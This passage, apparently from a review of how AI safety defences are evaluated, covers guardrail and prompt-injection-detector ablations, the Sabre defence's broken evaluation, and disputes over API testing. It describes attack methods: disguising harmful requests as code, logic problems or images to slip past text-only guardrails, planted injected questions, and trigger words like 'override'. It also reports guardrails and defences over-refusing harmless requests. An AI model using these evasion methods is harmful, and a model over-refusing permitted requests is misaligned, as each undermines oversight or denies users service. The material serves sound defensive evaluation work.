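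Testing one part of a defence alone can also credit that part with protection that comes from the test itself. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, sent 17 attack probes to four simulated language-model services. The probes produced 40 findings of vulnerable behaviour on the service with no defence, 25 on the one with only a filter for known jailbreak phrases, 6 on the one with only usage limits, and none on the one with both plus two further controls.

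The usage limits removed all 12 jailbreak findings, even though they can't detect jailbreaks. They rejected any requests beyond five per second, and the test sent requests faster than that. In a separate test with slower requests, the limits blocked no jailbreaks.

The study's main limitation is that the four services were stubs, small programs that mostly repeat the prompt, so the results don't show how a real model would respond. Maiorano also notes that the study can't detect interactions, which would require a full factorial design.

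### What it means to remove a part

Switching off one part of a defence can change more than that part. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş studied this in BARBICAN, their research group's system for checking an agent's tool calls for injected instructions. Its early stages decide clear cases and send uncertain ones to a classifier, and BARBICAN blocks anything still unresolved after that. In a test with 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, 7,453 reached the classifier.

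Testers who switch off the classifier must decide what happens to those 7,453 prompts. They can also leave it in place and replace its answers with a constant. The table shows how many of BARBICAN's decisions changed in each case.

| Change to the classifier | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Switched off, prompts allowed unless a later check objects | 674 |
| Switched off, prompts left unresolved | 135 |
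| Switched off, prompts treated as malicious | 12 |
| Left on, answer always "malicious" | 12 |
| Left on, answer always "harmless" | 140 |

An ordinary ablation would probably use the first method. That lowered the share of malicious prompts that BARBICAN detected from 80.7% to 75.3%, so the classifier would get credit for 5.4 points. But when the answer was always "malicious", BARBICAN detected 80.8% with the same number of false alarms, so a component that ignored its input did as well as the classifier in this position.

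The classifier had little influence because BARBICAN blocks unresolved prompts by default. A "harmless" answer could release only 152 of the 7,453 prompts, and all 152 were attacks. So even a perfect classifier could not have beaten the constant answer. When the researchers installed a stronger classifier, it correctly classified 202 prompts as harmless, but BARBICAN still blocked them all.

This result comes from one system with unusually strict release rules, though a simulation built from public classifiers gave the same result whenever almost everything the earlier stages passed on was an attack. Replacing a part's output with a constant adds little work to any ablation. It resembles the test in which Lucas and colleagues replaced a defence's random draws with fixed ones.

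### The baseline that refuses everything

The constant answer "malicious" also works as a baseline for a whole defence. A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, which no real defence can beat, but it is useless. A low attack success rate is therefore evidence of a good defence only if the system still answers harmless requests. Testers can combine the two results in one measure:

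discrimination = share of harmful requests blocked − share of harmless requests blocked

Refusing everything scores 100 − 100 = 0, and so does answering everything. Refusing 40% of requests at random also scores 0, since it blocks harmful and harmless requests equally often.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three guardrails blocked 100 harmful text requests, 100 harmless ones chosen because they sound risky, and 100 ordinary harmless ones.

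| Guardrail | Harmful, blocked | Risky-sounding but harmless, blocked | Ordinary harmless, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 76 | 14 |

WildGuard looks best on harmful requests alone, but its discrimination on risky-sounding harmless requests is only 22 points, compared with 71 for Llama Guard 3. On ordinary harmless requests, WildGuard is slightly ahead, at 87 points to 80. A hospital or a security company, whose users often ask risky-sounding questions, might prefer Llama Guard 3.

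Some defences refuse almost everything. SAGE wraps each request in instructions that tell the model to check it for harm. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with an unrelated image attached to each request, at most 1% of disguised attacks succeeded, but the model also refused all 100 harmless requests.

SAGE is not the only cause of this. Without any defence, the model refused 78 of the same harmless requests when they came with the image and 11 when they didn't. Tests on harmless requests therefore need an undefended baseline too. The harmless requests were also in plain language, while the attacks were disguised, so the test doesn't show how SAGE treats harmless requests that look encoded, such as real code.

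Combined safeguards can also refuse more harmless prompts than their separate refusal rates suggest. The seven that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested refused 83% of harmless prompts when used together, compared with the 60% predicted from their separate rates.

### The guardrail's share of the refusals

In a system with a guardrail, either the guardrail can block a request or the model can refuse it because of its own safety training. Developers usually publish only total refusals, and readers tend to credit the guardrail with all of them. Zhang and colleagues counted the two kinds separately.

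This takes no extra model runs. When the guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request, so no request counts twice. Testers count the guardrail's blocks by looking for exactly that message. A judge model then counts the refusals among the remaining replies. The guardrail's share is

share = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

The researchers put WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two open models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They used 100 harmful requests in each test. In some tests they disguised the requests as unfinished computer programs or formal logic problems.

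| What WildGuard read | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 91 and 36 | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

In the image test, the text was only "Answer the question shown in the image", which contained nothing for WildGuard to block. Every refusal came from the models, 91 from InternVL3 and 36 from Pixtral.

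When the text was disguised, WildGuard recognised fewer than a third of the attacks, which was fewer than the model refused. Attacks succeeded 25–48% of the time.

The 99% share came from the testers' choice to give WildGuard the original benchmark request while the model received the disguised version. The attack success rate fell to 1%. A deployed guardrail could not have seen the original request, because the attacker sends only the disguised one.

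All three tests would have the same description in most published results tables. The 41–45% and 99% shares held up when the researchers collected the data again, but they come from one guardrail and two kinds of disguise, and other combinations would give different numbers.

### Text-only guardrails and images

To test the effect of images more directly, Zhang and colleagues sent the same 100 undisguised harmful requests once as text and once as pictures of that text. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which read only text, blocked 100 and 81 of the text requests and none of the pictures. GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images, blocked 99 in both cases.

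The two text-only guardrails never received the images and let through every image request, harmful or harmless, so their discrimination on images was zero.

The total number of refusals can hide this failure. On InternVL3, the system refused all 100 image requests with GuardReasoner-VL and 91 with either text-only guardrail. GuardReasoner-VL made 99 of the 100 refusals, but the text-only guardrails made none of theirs.

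Pixtral complies with harmful requests more readily. Attacks on it through images succeeded 60% of the time without a defence, 59% and 61% with the text-only guardrails, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. A developer who relied on the 91 refusals and then replaced InternVL3 with Pixtral would have lost most of the system's protection without changing the guardrail.

### A benefit that shrank from 63 points to 3

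The choice of what a defence may read can also distort its measured effect on attack success. ECSO, a defence for models that accept images, lets the model answer and then asks it whether the answer is harmful. If so, the model describes the image in words and answers again from the description alone. ECSO does nothing when a request has no image.

Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated image to disguised text requests, which was enough to activate ECSO. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with the requests disguised as code, the attack success rate was 68% without the image and 5% with it, an apparent benefit of 63 percentage points. But in that test, ECSO's follow-up questions to the model contained the plain request. When they contained the disguised request, as they would in real use, the benefit was 3 points, which could easily be chance.

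The researchers had collected the two sets of results on different days, so they repeated both in one run. The benefit with the disguised request was then 11 points, still not statistically significant. ECSO had a clear benefit of 15 to 27 points in three of the seven combinations of model and disguise, and no clear benefit in the other four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model on which the choice of request made little difference.

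The researchers then ran an ablation on ECSO, using the two open models. They put the plain request into one follow-up question at a time and left the disguised version in the others. They had predicted that the question about harm would matter most, but changing it made no significant difference. Changing the question that produces the final answer did matter. With the code disguise, it cut the attack success rate from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral. The rate fell because the model now received an undisguised harmful request at that step and often refused it, not because ECSO had become better at detecting attacks.

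Some defences are not affected. SemanticSmooth rewords the prompt several times and chooses a reply by majority vote. On InternVL3, it cut the success rate of the code attack from 57% to 2–3%, regardless of which version of the request the vote used.

The error is easy to make because one widely used benchmark stores the plain and disguised requests side by side without marking which is which. But the researchers checked that benchmark and the code of four other test programs and found no published result that the error had inflated. The only known case is their own earlier evaluation of ECSO.

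### Credit and protection

Zhang and colleagues stress that the guardrail's share measures which component refused, not how much harm the guardrail prevented. The guardrail acts first, so its share includes every request that both it and the model would have refused.

A guardrail can make most of the refusals without reducing the number of successful attacks. Without a guardrail, InternVL3 let only 5 of 100 harmful text requests succeed. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of these requests and made 84% of all refusals, but 5 attacks still succeeded. WildGuard blocked all 100 text requests to each model it protected, which prevented 5 successful attacks on InternVL3 and 45 on Pixtral.

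The share of refusals that come from the guardrail helps developers judge what would happen if they changed the model or if attackers found a channel that the guardrail can't read. A low share doesn't mean the system is unsafe, since the model's own training may be enough.

### Repair and suppression

Two defences with the same attack success rate can also differ in what they do with the text that contained the attack, as SecAlign and DefensiveTokens did. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* distinguishes these cases with planted questions that have three possible outcomes. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a document where the attacker has planted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that follows the injection answers "California", one that treats it as part of the document adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. An ordinary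 attack success rate scores the last two the same.

Llama 3.1 8B without a defence followed the planted question in 49% of the examples. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* reports what happened to those examples once a defence was in place:

| Outcome | SecAlign | DefensiveTokens |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired: the model treats the text as data | 54.0% | 26.8% |
| Suppressed: the model ignores the text | 36.6% | 60.3% |
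| Still follows the injection | 1.2% | 3.0% |

For suppression, the equivalent of the refuse-everything baseline is a filter that deletes any sentence resembling an instruction. It would stop every injection written as such a sentence, but a translation service that used it would silently drop parts of its customers' documents.

Whether suppression is acceptable depends on the costs. Suppose that a passage is an attack with probability α, that following an attack costs C_attack, and that dropping a harmless passage costs C_loss. Dropping the passage is better when

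α > C_loss / (C_loss + C_attack)

If a successful attack is nine times as bad as losing a passage, as it might be for an agent that makes payments, the system should drop anything with more than a 10% chance of being an attack. If losing a passage is nine times as bad as a successful attack, as it might be in translation, the threshold is 90%.

Further training can reduce suppression. The researchers trained SecAlign further, rewarding it most for treating planted text as data, less for ignoring it and least for following it. On editing tasks held out of this training, the model handled 43.2% of planted text as data before the training and 80.6% after. It followed the injection in about 1% of cases both before and after. The planted questions were fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker might do better against the retrained model.

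### Surface cues and matched controls

A defence can also get credit for recognising attacks when it is reacting to something that often accompanies them. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* tests for this by making two altered copies of a harmless prompt. One adds a word that is common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", and the other adds a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. The defence is reacting to the attack word itself if only that word raises the refusal rate, but if both words do, the cause may be that any inserted word makes the prompt look odd.

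*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* reports that attack words raised refusals by 40 to 50 points and that matched words did not, but it gives no figures for the matched words. The large increases occurred in only two of the five separate detectors tested. Refusals rose by at most 12 points in models retrained to resist injection, and fell slightly in one of them. The figures also compare different sets of prompts, about 4,000 ordinary ones and 113 that each contained three attack words.

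Removing the attack words from those 113 prompts gives a fairer comparison. The table shows how often each detector flagged harmless prompts as attacks.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
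| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The attack words account for most of Protect AI's false alarms on these prompts. This may partly explain why agents protected by the company's detector completed so few of their tasks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Removing the words lowered Lakera Guard's false alarm rate by only 11 points, so something else about the prompts must also have triggered it. FMOPS and Deepset flagged about two-thirds of even the ordinary harmless prompts. They may block many attacks, but a detector that flagged every prompt would do the same without distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts.

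Removing words can make a sentence nonsensical, which could itself affect a detector. The matched insertions avoid that problem, so the two controls work best together.

A defence that depends on particular words also misses attacks that avoid them. Maiorano had a language model reword jailbreaks without their usual phrases. The phrase filter blocked 4 of the 20 originals but only 5 of the 100 reworded versions. The samples are small, and some rewording may have weakened the attacks. Testers can apply the same idea to any detector by adding attack words to harmless requests and removing them from harmful ones.

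## Errors that disable a defence or the attack on it

A defence that makes no difference in a test may be ineffective, or it may never have run. If a defence seems to work very well, a mistake in the evaluation code may have disabled the attack. Developers should drop an ineffective defence, but switch on an inactive one and repeat the test. They should repair a disabled attack before drawing any conclusion.

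The table gives invented results for an image classifier. In each case the testers use the same 1,000 images.

| Situation | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack | Unattacked images whose label differs from the undefended model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 94.0% | 50.0% | – |
| The defence runs but does not help | 93.1% | 49.6% | 23 |
| The defence never runs | 94.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
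| The defence runs, but the attack is disabled | 93.1% | 93.1% | 23 |

An ineffective defence usually still changes some answers, even if the averages end up close to the undefended model's, whereas an inactive one reproduces the undefended model's results exactly. If the attack draws new random numbers on each run, accuracy under attack may shift by about a percentage point, but accuracy without an attack will still match exactly. A disabled attack leaves accuracy about the same as it is without an attack, or slightly higher.

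With language models, an inactive guardrail blocks nothing, so the attack success rate is the same as with no guardrail. A disabled attack succeeds about as often as sending the harmful request unchanged.

Developers are more likely to notice an inactive defence than a disabled attack. An inactive defence looks useless, so they will probably investigate, but a disabled attack makes their defence look excellent and gives them little reason to check.

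Disabled attacks are common in the detailed results of AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark in which language-model agents attack image defences. One simplified defence had 92.3% accuracy both without an attack and under the attack that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote, but an attack by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its accuracy to 0.2%. GPT-4o's attack on another defence raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8%. Carlini and colleagues also describe an agent that had to supply a gradient for a step without one and wrote code that returned the sum of the input pixels, which gives an attack no useful direction.

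### Sabre: impossible results

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defence that filters and reconstructs each image before classification to remove an attacker's changes. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for its 2024 meeting. In the blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) argues that the reviewers could have spotted the problem from the published results alone.

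In one set of results for Sabre, accuracy was 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre removes noise from the images, which makes the classifier more accurate. But Carlini points out that, if this were right, an attack that returned every image unchanged would be stronger than the ones in the paper.

The other warning came from the MNIST handwritten digits at a budget of 0.5, where the grey-image bound makes accuracy above 10% impossible. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), the research paper on the same attack, gives Sabre's reported accuracy as 92.66%, and the blog post cites a plot that shows more than 60%.

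A similar paper, accepted at the same conference the year before, reported an attack success rate of about 30% at a budget of 2.5. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1 is already enough to replace any image with any other.

### One line of code

Sabre's evaluation code wrapped the defence's filter in BPDA, a method for attacking through steps that have no usable gradient. The filter did have a usable gradient, and the wrapper prevented the attack from using it.

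A small invented example shows how this can stop an attack. Suppose that a filter replaces two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, with their average, and that the classifier computes

score = 3·z₁ − 2·z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the filtered values. Both equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the score does too. The true gradient is (0.5, 0.5), and an attacker who wants a lower score should lower both pixels. If both start at 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

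A BPDA wrapper that treats the filter as if it returned its input unchanged gives the gradient (3, −2) instead. The attacker then lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount, so the average and the score both stay at 0.5, however many steps the attack takes.

Carlini removed Sabre's wrapper by changing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. The wrapper affects only the gradient that the attack receives, so removing it did not weaken the defence.

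Running the same attack on an undefended network would not have exposed this error, because the wrapper was part of the defended model's code. PGD would have worked on the undefended network and failed on Sabre, as it would against a good defence.

### The later versions

Diallo and Patras told Carlini that their first code release had been incomplete, and they published a new one. It added a step that the paper had not described, which rounds the pixel values. The code chooses the number of decimal places from the perturbation budget:

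decimals = max(min(−⌊log₁₀(1.25ε)⌋ − 1, 1), 0)

where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. At a budget of 8/255 this gives one decimal place, so each value moves to the nearest tenth. At 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, it gives none, and every pixel becomes either black or white. This is called binarization.

Binarization alone is a strong defence on MNIST. Most pixels in these images are close to 0 or 1, and a change of 0.3 can move a pixel across 0.5 only if the pixel starts between 0.2 and 0.8. The revised Sabre therefore has to beat a network that uses only binarization.

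The new code calculated a gradient for the rounding step that pointed the attack in the wrong direction. Adding a BPDA wrapper to that step fixed the error. The original code had the opposite problem, using BPDA on a step that didn't need it. After the fix, attacks on MNIST succeeded 21% of the time, compared with a reported 13% for binarization alone.

This left no evidence that the filter helped. The 8-point gap is weaker evidence that it hurt. Testers could check whether the filter did harm by running the same attack on one network with and without it.

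Diallo and Patras then said that the revised version needed another change to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks to ask for details and also contacted the conference's programme chairs, without result. He published the attack on 6 May 2024. The third version arrived later that month as a patch of about 300 lines. Carlini commented out one line, and accuracy fell from 90% to 0%. The accuracy of a fourth version fell to 4%.

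Carlini reports that Diallo and Patras defended the omissions from their paper by saying that the missing details were not fundamental to the method and that conference papers have limited space. Carlini answers that the rounding is either necessary, in which case the paper should have described it, or unnecessary, in which case the defence is insecure without it. The 0% result for the original version supports this.

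A bug in released code does not by itself refute a paper. Researchers often tidy their code before publishing it and can introduce errors that were not in the original experiments, as Carlini acknowledges. But the Sabre paper itself reported impossible results, so the original evaluation must have contained an error too.

### Sabre since July 2024

Carlini last revised *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* on 1 July 2024. In March 2025, AutoAdvExBench included three versions of Sabre among its targets. The table shows the accuracy remaining after attacks written by different agents.

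| Benchmark entry | Without an attack | Most effective agent | Least effective agent with a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABRE | 99.8% | 3.1% | 98.9% |
| SABRE V2 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| SABRE V3 | 87.9% | 18.6% | 88.3% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the most effective attacks on the first and third entries. With its reasoning mode on, the same model's attack on the first entry left accuracy at 98.9%. On V3, accuracy was slightly higher under two agents' attacks than with no attack, so those attacks probably did nothing useful.

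Only one agent has a result for V2, and its attack barely lowered accuracy. If this entry is the version with the faulty rounding, that attack was too weak, because Carlini reached a 21% success rate on MNIST. Even that rate would fall short of the benchmark's threshold for a break.

Carlini and colleagues caution that their benchmark results are not definitive for any defence, because they may have tested simplified versions of the defences or used poor settings. Carlini also led both studies, so the benchmark is not fully independent confirmation, although the agents wrote these attacks.

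### Comparing outputs with the defence on and off

Testers can find an inactive defence by running the same inputs through the system with the defence on and then off, and comparing each pair of outputs. For a classifier, they should compare the scores as well as the labels, since a defence can change every score without changing any label. If all the scores match to the last digit, the switch probably does nothing.

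A filter that acts only on suspicious inputs should leave harmless ones alone, so identical outputs with and without the filter are a good result on harmless inputs. To detect a disabled filter, the comparison has to include inputs that should trigger it.

Randomness makes exact matching of outputs unreliable. Some agents in AutoAdvExBench rebuilt a randomised defence correctly but did not realise it, because its outputs differed from the original's. Testers can fix the random draws, or run the system twice with the defence off to see how much the outputs vary anyway. If 40 of 100 replies from a language model change between two runs without a defence, and 42 change when testers turn the defence on, there is no sign that the defence did anything.

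Testers can use the same comparison to check changes to the attack code. Adding or removing a gradient wrapper should not change the model's predictions on unaltered images. If the predictions change, the testers are no longer attacking the same model. The batch-normalisation error, in which a network's behaviour changed during the attack, is one such fault.

A difference between the two runs shows only that the switch changed something. It could have changed the image size or prompt format, for instance, while the protective step stayed off. Testers therefore also need to record what the defence does.

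### Logging how often the defence acts

A useful log records how many inputs reached the defence, how many it finished checking, and how many it changed or blocked.

| Reached the guardrail | Checked | Blocked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The system never calls the guardrail |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | The guardrail fails with an error, and the system lets the input through |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | The guardrail runs but does not recognise the attacks |
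| 100 | 100 | 60 | The guardrail is working, at least on some attacks |

A results table that gives only the attack success rate would show the same figure for the first three rows. The third row also covers a text-only guardrail that receives a harmless sentence while the harmful request is in an image. Testers can recognise that case by logging the guardrail's input.

Microsoft advises developers who use its Azure OpenAI service to check whether the content filter cut off a reply and whether the filter's result contains an error. The second check matters because an unblocked reply may have passed the filter, or the filter may have failed to examine it.

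A count of zero blocks in the log is informative only if the log covers enough inputs. If a guardrail would normally block 10% of a set of attacks, the chance that it blocks none of 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, assuming the attacks are independent. With only ten attacks, the chance is 35%.

### Sending an input that must trigger the defence

Testers can also send an input that the defence must act on if it is working. This is a positive control for the defence, just as an undefended model is a positive control for the attack. If the defence rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth, a value of 0.27 should reach the classifier as 0.3. If the defence is a guardrail, a blatantly harmful request in plain language should return the guardrail's fixed message. A refusal in the model's own words doesn't show that the guardrail is working, because the model might have refused without it.

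The control should use the same interface as the rest of the test. Triggering a defence in a company's web application is weak evidence that the defence is active in its developer interface. Testers should also repeat the control at the end, in case someone changed the settings partway through.

Sabre would have passed this control, because its filter ran on every image. The fault was in the gradients the attack received, so testers need controls on both the defence and the attack.

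### Testing the released version

These checks apply to one version of a system, so testers should run them on the code and trained model that the developers released. Anyone who rebuilt Sabre from its paper, for example, would have left out the rounding, which the paper did not describe. The released code also allowed Carlini to find the wrapper. Sabre went through four versions, so a test result means little unless the testers say which one they used.

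Released code often doesn't run. For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 defence papers with public code and reproduced 46 of them after a few hours' work on each. Most failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions. Testers who rebuild a defence can introduce errors, as the DEEPSEC team did with adversarial training, so they should first check that their version matches the published accuracy on ordinary inputs.

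When the code does run, agents can do some of the testing. *Claudini* suggests that an autonomous research agent could replace a fixed set of attacks for testing a newly proposed defence. The paper describes its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

### Disputes over developer interfaces

Outside testers often cannot see whether a company's safeguards are running. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2 November 2026) covers a test of seven chatbot products by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The testers faced this difficulty too, although they used ordinary questions from voters rather than attacks. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong. For Anthropic's Claude, the figure was about one in three.

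Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active, because the testers had done part of the work through its API. The testers said they had compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface in a separate internal study and found similar results.

That is useful evidence against Anthropic's explanation, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards ran. Comparable results could mean that they ran on both the web and the API, on neither, or only on the web without helping. A small study could also miss a real benefit. If the error rate were 33% through the API and 20% on the web, a comparison with 50 separate questions on each would have a standard error of about 9 points, so the 13-point gap could easily look like chance. A larger comparison on identical questions, with a log of when each safeguard acted, would show whether the safeguards ran and whether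 they helped.

NPR's test shows that a safeguard can trigger without preventing the behaviour it is meant to stop. Its reporters asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for. All five declined at first, so a log of refusals would have recorded a success for each. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list, four of the five supplied one that matched the voter's stated politics.

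Companies have raised the same objection before. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) describes a workshop at which election officials and AI researchers tested five models through their APIs and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not use Llama 2, a model for developers, to ask about elections. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* acknowledges that API answers may differ from a chatbot's, but notes that many developers build products on these APIs. The result can therefore be valid for those products even if it is wrong for the company's own chatbot.

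In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate judged 63 of 120 GPT-5 answers harmful, compared with 52 of 120 for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI responded, according to Futurism, that the study had used the API rather than ChatGPT with its additional safeguards. Even without that problem, the 9-point increase would be weak evidence that GPT-5 was less safe, because the standard error of the difference is 6.4 points if the two sets of answers are separate samples.

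### Configuration faults that companies confirmed

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute tested the whole product, from the user's input to the final reply, and found configuration faults that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the moderation model separately could give excellent results while such faults left the product unprotected. OpenAI says it fixed the faults.

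OpenAI also deliberately switched off some safeguards so that the institute could examine parts of the system separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. This made testing more efficient but gave the testers an advantage that real attackers lack. Towards the end of testing, finding an attack that evaded all the moderation also set off many warnings, which OpenAI expects would have led to a ban in normal use. A success rate measured with bans disabled therefore does not estimate how often attackers would succeed against the public product.

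A configuration problem also affected tests of GPT-5.5 in 2026. The institute spent six hours developing a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final set-up because of a configuration issue in the version OpenAI provided, according to the company's system card for the model.

OpenAI reports that the final set-up blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak that other outside testers had found in separate campaigns. They found these jailbreaks on earlier configurations, so the result covers only known attacks.
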